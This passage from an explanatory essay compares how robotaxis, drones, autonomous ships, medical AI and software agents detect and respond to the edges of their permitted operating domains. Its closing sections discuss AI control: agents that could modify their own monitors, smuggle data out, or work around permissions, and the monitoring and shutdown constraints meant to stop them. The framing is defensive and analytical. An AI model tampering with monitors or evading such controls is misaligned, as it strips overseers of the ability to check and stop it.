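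The public record consists almost entirely of failures, because no recall is filed when a robotaxi slows down for roadworks and moves over correctly. The table therefore does not mean that these vehicles never police their own limits.

### What a few incidents can't establish

We cannot calculate a rate from the 11 freeway entries since 1 October because nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars passed correctly. The company's figure of 10,000 construction zones a day would amount to 400,000 between 1 October and 9 November, or one entry for every 36,000 zones. But that figure dates from May and apparently includes ordinary streets. If only 1% of the zones were on freeways, the rate would be one entry for every 360. To judge either rate, we would also need to know how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which some do when drunk, lost or sleepy.

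The entries aren't independent either. Waymo's filings and the later reports describe 24 entries, 18 of them on four days (five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, and three each on 5 and 9 November). Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. If each of those days involved a single closure, the 24 entries came from at most ten separate situations.

For the same reason, the absence of injuries is only mildly reassuring. If each entry had a one in ten chance of injuring somebody, 11 independent entries would still have a 31% chance of injuring no one (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). These entries came in clusters, so they are weaker evidence than 11 independent ones.

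The incidents also can't show whether the June software update made the cars better at handling freeway closures. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, so its cars may have met more closures, and their rate of mistakes could have fallen even though the mistakes continued. The autumn incidents do show that the update had not solved the problem, as even one new entry would have. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for passing buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, and most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place.

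The Tesla inquiry has the same gap. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles might be many or few, depending on how far people drove with FSD in glare, fog and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, which would help but would not separate foggy miles from clear ones. NHTSA also believes that limitations Tesla described in its data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. The inquiry has not so far shown that FSD crashes more often in fog than human drivers do.

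### The same facts under each definition

Waymo looks safe when judged by positive risk balance. It reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have over the same distance, and an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found that its crash rate per million miles was falling. California still barred the fleet from freeways because of incursions that had injured nobody.

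This decision seems to support Koopman and Widen's argument that a good average does not excuse specific dangerous behaviour, but a regulator who cared only about averages could have made the same one. The department let the service continue on surface streets, where Waymo's published comparison with human drivers shows good averages. It closed freeways to the service, and the comparison excludes those.

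But that regulator would have had trouble deciding when to act, because serious crashes in roadworks are rare. It might not have had a statistical case against the fleet until cars had hit several workers. The department acted on how often the cars repeated the behaviour, and published no estimate of the harm the behaviour would cause.

The broader automotive definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, fits the facts better. A car driving fast among pedestrians is dangerous even if it hasn't hit anyone, and Waymo itself justified the recall in its June filing by citing the increased potential for collisions. The term "imminent hazard" also describes a risk. Someone who holds this definition can accept the ban without changing the definition, but has to judge how likely a serious injury was.

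Defining safety only within a specified environment fits the facts worst. If Waymo's approved scope excludes closed lanes, the claim that its cars are safe within that scope remains true even when a car drives past the workers. The department's terms for lifting the ban concern how the cars respond to the closure, which that claim would not cover.

Under the constraint-based definition, the relevant limit is that a car must not enter a lane closed for people to work in. The cars broke this limit repeatedly, and their record elsewhere cannot make up for that. But California did not treat the limit as absolute. After incursions in May, the department allowed Waymo back onto freeways once the company had made corrections, and it imposed the ban only when the problem returned. Nobody has published how many violations the department will tolerate. A constraint meant for use before launch would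 need such a number, because requiring zero incursions would probably exclude human drivers too.

The ban may also indirectly cause some crashes. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will drive themselves or ride with a human driver. If Waymo's cars are otherwise safer than people at freeway speeds, a few of those trips will end in crashes that would not have happened in a Waymo. Until Waymo publishes data comparing its cars with human drivers on freeways, there is no good way to weigh those crashes against the danger to road workers.

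Regulators did all this without adopting a new definition of safety. NHTSA used its ordinary powers over defects, and California used its control over permits. Both still asked how a vehicle detects its limits and what it does next, NHTSA in its letter to Tesla and California in its terms for Waymo's return. California imposed its ban seven months after the first incursion in Waymo's recall report. If Waymo had needed to provide the same evidence before it opened freeways to passengers, it might have found the problem on a test track, but only if its tests had included the gap between two cones.

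## Self-policing in aircraft, ships, medicine and software agents

California acted against Waymo only after its cars had repeatedly driven past the cones. In Europe, drone operators must plan before the first flight for what to do if a drone leaves its permitted area. Koopman and Widen wrote their definitions for road vehicles but suggested they might also be useful for other autonomous systems. Whether another sector needs them depends on what its specified environment is, who keeps the system inside it, and what happens when the system reaches its edge.

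### Drones: a box of air with a margin

Drone operators in the EU usually have to submit a risk assessment for flights that are too risky for the general rules. The standard method is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The agency aims for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, to match crewed aviation.

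The specified environment is mostly a volume of air, with two margins around it:

1. In normal operation, the drone stays inside the "flight geography".
2. Around this is the "contingency volume". A drone that enters it must return or make a safe landing.
3. Around that, on the ground, is the "ground risk buffer". If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the operator must end the flight immediately, and the drone should come down inside the buffer.

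Under the simplest rule, the buffer is at least as wide as the drone's maximum height. If the delivery company replaced its van with a drone that flew at up to 100 metres, it would need a buffer at least 100 metres wide.

One way to meet the containment standard is to show that the drone leaves its volume less than once per 1,000 flight hours, or once per 10,000 where the risk to neighbouring areas is high. At the two higher levels of containment, no single failure may carry a drone beyond the buffer. An independent flight termination system, such as one that cuts the motors, can meet this requirement.

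People and software share enforcement. A remote crew is normally responsible, with help from "geo-caging", which keeps a drone inside a volume, and "geo-fencing", which keeps it out of one. The pilot of a highly automated drone may be unable to intervene, so the drone has to do more of the enforcement itself.

Ending a flight can hurt someone, and EASA's proposal, published in sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* (2021), describes termination as an emergency measure rather than a standard response. The operator must therefore count the people who live under the buffer as well as those under the flight area. Although EASA defines safety in terms of acceptable risk, the assessment covers what happens outside the intended volume. This supports the view that regulators can require self-policing without redefining safety.

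The box a drone must stay inside is easier to police than most limits, because satellite positioning directly measures whether the drone is inside it. Staying in the box doesn't protect the drone from heavy rain. EASA lets designers set a rain limit instead of making a drone fully waterproof, but someone then has to keep the drone out of rain above that limit.

Test flights can supply some of the evidence for reliability. EASA accepts 30, 300 or 3,000 failure-free hours, depending on the level of risk, provided the tests cover the full range of conditions in which the drone will fly. By the formula used earlier for deaths per mile, 3,000 hours without a loss of control show with 95% confidence that the rate of such losses is at most one per 1,000 hours. EASA does not consider this method feasible for the riskiest operations, which would need far more hours.

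### Machine learning in aviation

Larger aircraft still have pilots, and EASA's work on machine learning assumes that a person remains involved. EASA's concept paper covers software that assists people (Level 1) or works alongside them (Level 2). Developers should design the system to check, while it runs, that its inputs are within its ODD, its outputs are within its performance limits, and its confidence is high enough. It should also record the results.

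The input check covers both the range and the distribution of the data. Suppose engineers trained a runway detector on images with the sun between 5 and 60 degrees above the horizon, but the sun was below 10 degrees in only 1% of them. At a northern airport in December, every image might be within that range, but half might have the sun below 10 degrees. A distribution check could reveal this problem, which a range check would miss, but perhaps only after many landings.

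At the edge of its operating domain, the system warns a person, who decides what to do, so the guidance covers detection thoroughly but has little need to address autonomous responses. In November 2025, EASA published a formal proposal covering the same two levels and planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Developers also have to work out the boundary largely by themselves. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies defining the operating domain as a key remaining difficulty under EASA's framework.

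### Ships: what to do when stopping is not enough

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the first global safety code for autonomous ships on 21 May 2026 (IMO, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*, but governments do not have to apply it. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that the agency expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

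IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) uses two kinds of boundary. Each ship has an "operational envelope", which describes its capabilities and limitations, including where it may sail, in what weather and with what data connection. Each autonomous system on board also has its own operational design domain (ODD). Unlike most ODDs for road vehicles, this includes internal events such as a failed component, so it comes closer to describing what the system can currently do.

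The code distinguishes several states, illustrated here with an invented ship whose envelope allows waves of up to 4 metres.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The ship is within its envelope | Everything works, in 2-metre waves |
| Degraded | One system has left its ODD, but the ship as a whole is within its envelope | One radar fails and another covers for it |
| Fallback | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state planned in advance | Waves reach 5 metres, so the ship slows and turns to face them |
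| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope without being in a fallback state, or is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident | The ship continues at full speed through 5-metre waves |

The van that kept driving through the cloudburst would be in an unsafe state under this definition. The definition also covers capability limits that nobody wrote into the envelope. But the code only requires a system to be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, so a ship could be in an unsafe state that none of its systems is required to detect.

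A stopped ship drifts, unlike a car, which usually stays where it is. At one knot, the ship would travel about 44 km in a day and could hit rocks or enter a shipping lane. The code therefore requires a plan for entering a fallback state, staying in it safely and recovering from it. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need to have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. If it cannot remain in any of them, contingency plans apply.

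People remain mainly responsible for enforcing the envelope. Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene, and the crew or remote operators must always be ready to take over. Human takeover is more realistic at sea than on a road because there is often more time. A ship travelling at 12 knots takes 25 minutes to reach an obstacle five nautical miles away, while the van's remote staff might have seconds. Self-policing still matters when the connection fails. For example, after a security incident that cuts communications, the ship should enter a fallback state and be able to stay there until somebody restores secure contact.

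NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* objects that the code deals mostly with risks to the ship's own systems, and less with risks those systems create for others. The code's chapter on risk assessment partly supports this, since it mentions people on board, the environment and the safety of the ship, but not people on other vessels. The section on fallback is broader and requires the response to avoid harm to other ships. Koopman and Widen's definition of loss would include such harm from the start.

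### Medicine: intended use

In medicine, the specified environment is part of a device's "intended use". ISO 14971, the main standard on risk management for medical devices, defines this as the use described in the manufacturer's specifications, instructions and other information. It typically includes the medical condition, the patients, the users and the place of use. The standard defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and it requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

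Doctors and nurses usually keep a medical device within its limits by choosing which patients to use it on. IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, does part of this job itself. It checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist reading them. If the photographs are too poor to read, it gives no diagnosis, and staff can retake them or send the patient to an eye specialist.

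Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). The system produced a result for 96% of the participants whose results they could compare. It detected 87% of cases of more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 91% of people without it. Before the trial, the researchers had set minimum targets of 85% for detection and 82.5% for clearing people without it, which worked like separate constraints.

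The share of patients who get a result matters too, since a system could improve its accuracy by rejecting every difficult photograph. A system that rejected half its patients would be of little use to a clinic, even if it were right about the rest.

The quality check covers only one kind of limit, photographs that are too poor to read. The trial included 198 people with more than mild disease, and the system missed about 25 of them (a detection rate of 87%) even though their photographs were good enough to read. The system also cannot tell from a photograph whether the patient is in its intended group, adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so staff have to check this.

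In a Utah-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

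The list works like a map boundary for a car. It limits the harm a bad decision can do without relying on the AI to detect its own mistakes. But the AI can still choose a permitted cream for a rash that only looks like acne.

The number of patients in each stage limits which errors the reviews can find. If one prescription in 200 were seriously wrong, there would be a 61% chance of finding no such error among the first 100 patients (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61) and about an 8% chance of finding none among 500. The early stages can therefore catch common errors but may miss rare ones, which the weekly sample could still find.

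### Software agents and the validated profile

A software agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code and running commands. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues studied an imaginary AI company that uses such an agent on its own software. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

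One of their methods builds on Leveson's account of accidents as failures of control. It starts with outcomes that the company wants to avoid, identifies hazardous states that could lead to them, and turns each hazard into constraints. For the hazard of giving an agent a problem beyond its "validated operational profile", they derive three:

1. The company must define the profile's boundaries and keep the agent's tasks within them.
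2. If a task exceeds the profile, the system must detect this and either halt or continue in a degraded mode with closer oversight.
3. If the agent has already completed such a task and caused losses, the system must quarantine the output, check or redo the work, and correct the boundary.

This closely resembles the van's specification but adds a duty to clean up afterwards. However, "the system" means the whole company, including its engineers and monitoring software, so a person or a separate program could detect that the task is out of bounds. The constraint therefore does not require the agent to know its own limits.

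Outside detection may be too slow. The public documents the study draws on describe monitoring in which people review suspicious cases about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent running ten commands a minute could run another 300 in that time. Carlucci and colleagues therefore add a constraint that the company must slow the agent down, or hold back its output, if it works faster than the monitoring can respond.

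The boundary can also move suddenly when a company installs a new model, because its abilities and habits may differ from those the engineers used to tune the monitors. The study found another gap in the published safety frameworks, which name somebody with authority to expand an agent's use before a full audit but nobody with authority to restrict it. A company may have privately given someone that authority. The study relied on public documents and had no operating data, so it describes possible hazards to check rather than failures the researchers observed.

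### Do language models know what they can do?

An agent that polices its own profile has to predict when it will fail. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked language models to estimate their chances of success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Several became more overconfident as they worked through longer tasks. After failing, some models became more cautious and made much better decisions about which tasks to accept, but others did not.

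*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports estimates of success that agents made before, during and after their work. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs, rather than whether it had succeeded, brought its estimates closest to the actual results.

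Overconfidence leads to bad decisions even if the agent reasons correctly from its estimate. Suppose that a success is worth 1 and a failure costs 3. Accepting a task is worthwhile if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3, so *p* > 0.75

where *p* is the probability of success. An agent that puts *p* at 0.77 accepts. If the true figure is 0.22, it loses 0.78 × 3 − 0.22 × 1 = 2.12 per task on average.

A company can correct for this if the estimates at least rank tasks in the right order. If the agent tends to give 0.9 to tasks it completes and 0.77 to tasks it fails, its owner can require an estimate of at least 0.85 before letting it proceed. No threshold helps if the agent gives 0.77 to every task. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested in both studies, so the exact figures may be out of date. A company would have to repeat the measurements for each new model anyway, because the right threshold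 may differ between models.

### Safety cases and rules for advanced AI

Safety cases proposed for advanced AI often still limit the claim of safety to a specified environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes an argument that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context", which is nearly the wording of the British defence standard. This limit makes sense when a company uses a model for one purpose behind a fixed set of safeguards. It works less well if customers can connect the model to tools the company has never seen.

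*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) shows where the clause enters the argument. It aims to show that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company will not smuggle out sensitive information. A team of testers trains models to try this in an imitation of the real workplace. The argument assumes that the safeguards are at least as effective in the real workplace as in the imitation. That assumption may become false if an engineer later gives the agent a new way to send messages, so the company needs somebody or something to notice the change if the safety case is to stay sound.

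Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts constraints first, as Koopman recommends for vehicles. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the September draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, a coding agent without permission to read a database would have to leave its task unfinished even if it had found another way in. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of what the company wants rather than how its models behave.

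### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

| System | Specified environment | Who enforces it | At the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van | Streets and weather | Mostly the van | Pull over or stop |
| Drone | Volume of air, plus weather limits | Remote crew and software | Return, land or end the flight |
| Cargo ship | Operational envelope | Human master, with onboard systems | Enter a fallback state |
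| Eye-screening system | Intended use and readable photographs | Clinic staff and the system | Give no diagnosis |
| Software agent | Permissions and validated tasks | The company's staff and software, and partly the agent | Halt or accept closer oversight |

A software agent's environment is harder to specify than a vehicle's. Engineers can measure rain, wave height or distance from a runway, but no instrument measures how far a request to "clean up the billing code" is from the tasks an agent has handled before. A small change in wording, or one unusual file, can turn a routine job into a difficult one. A company can, however, list the files an agent may change and the commands it may run, and use a separate program to block everything else. Like a drone's geo-cage, these permissions limit where the agent can act without showing whether it is competent there.

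The agent's environment may also include its own safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues describe coding agents that can read the code of the programs that monitor them and are technically capable of trying to change it. They therefore include a constraint that requires developers to keep monitoring tools and safety tests independent of the system being checked.

Stopping is often much less risky for a software agent than for a van in a traffic lane or a ship near rocks, because a half-finished program can wait until morning for an engineer. But an agent halted after deleting old records and before writing the new ones may leave a database corrupted. Programs it started may keep running, and other software may already have used its output. Engineers can reduce these problems by requiring that changes happen completely or not at all, and that the agent get approval before doing anything irreversible.

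A mediocre failure detector is worth having when each stop takes little time to check. Suppose that an agent fails at 200 of 1,000 tasks, and that its self-assessment flags 70% of the failures but also 20% of the successes. An engineer would have to check 140 real failures and 160 false alarms, which takes 25 hours at five minutes each. If catching a failure early saves an hour of repairs, the detector saves 140 hours. The same false-alarm rate would be unworkable for a van, because it would stop on a fifth of its good trips.
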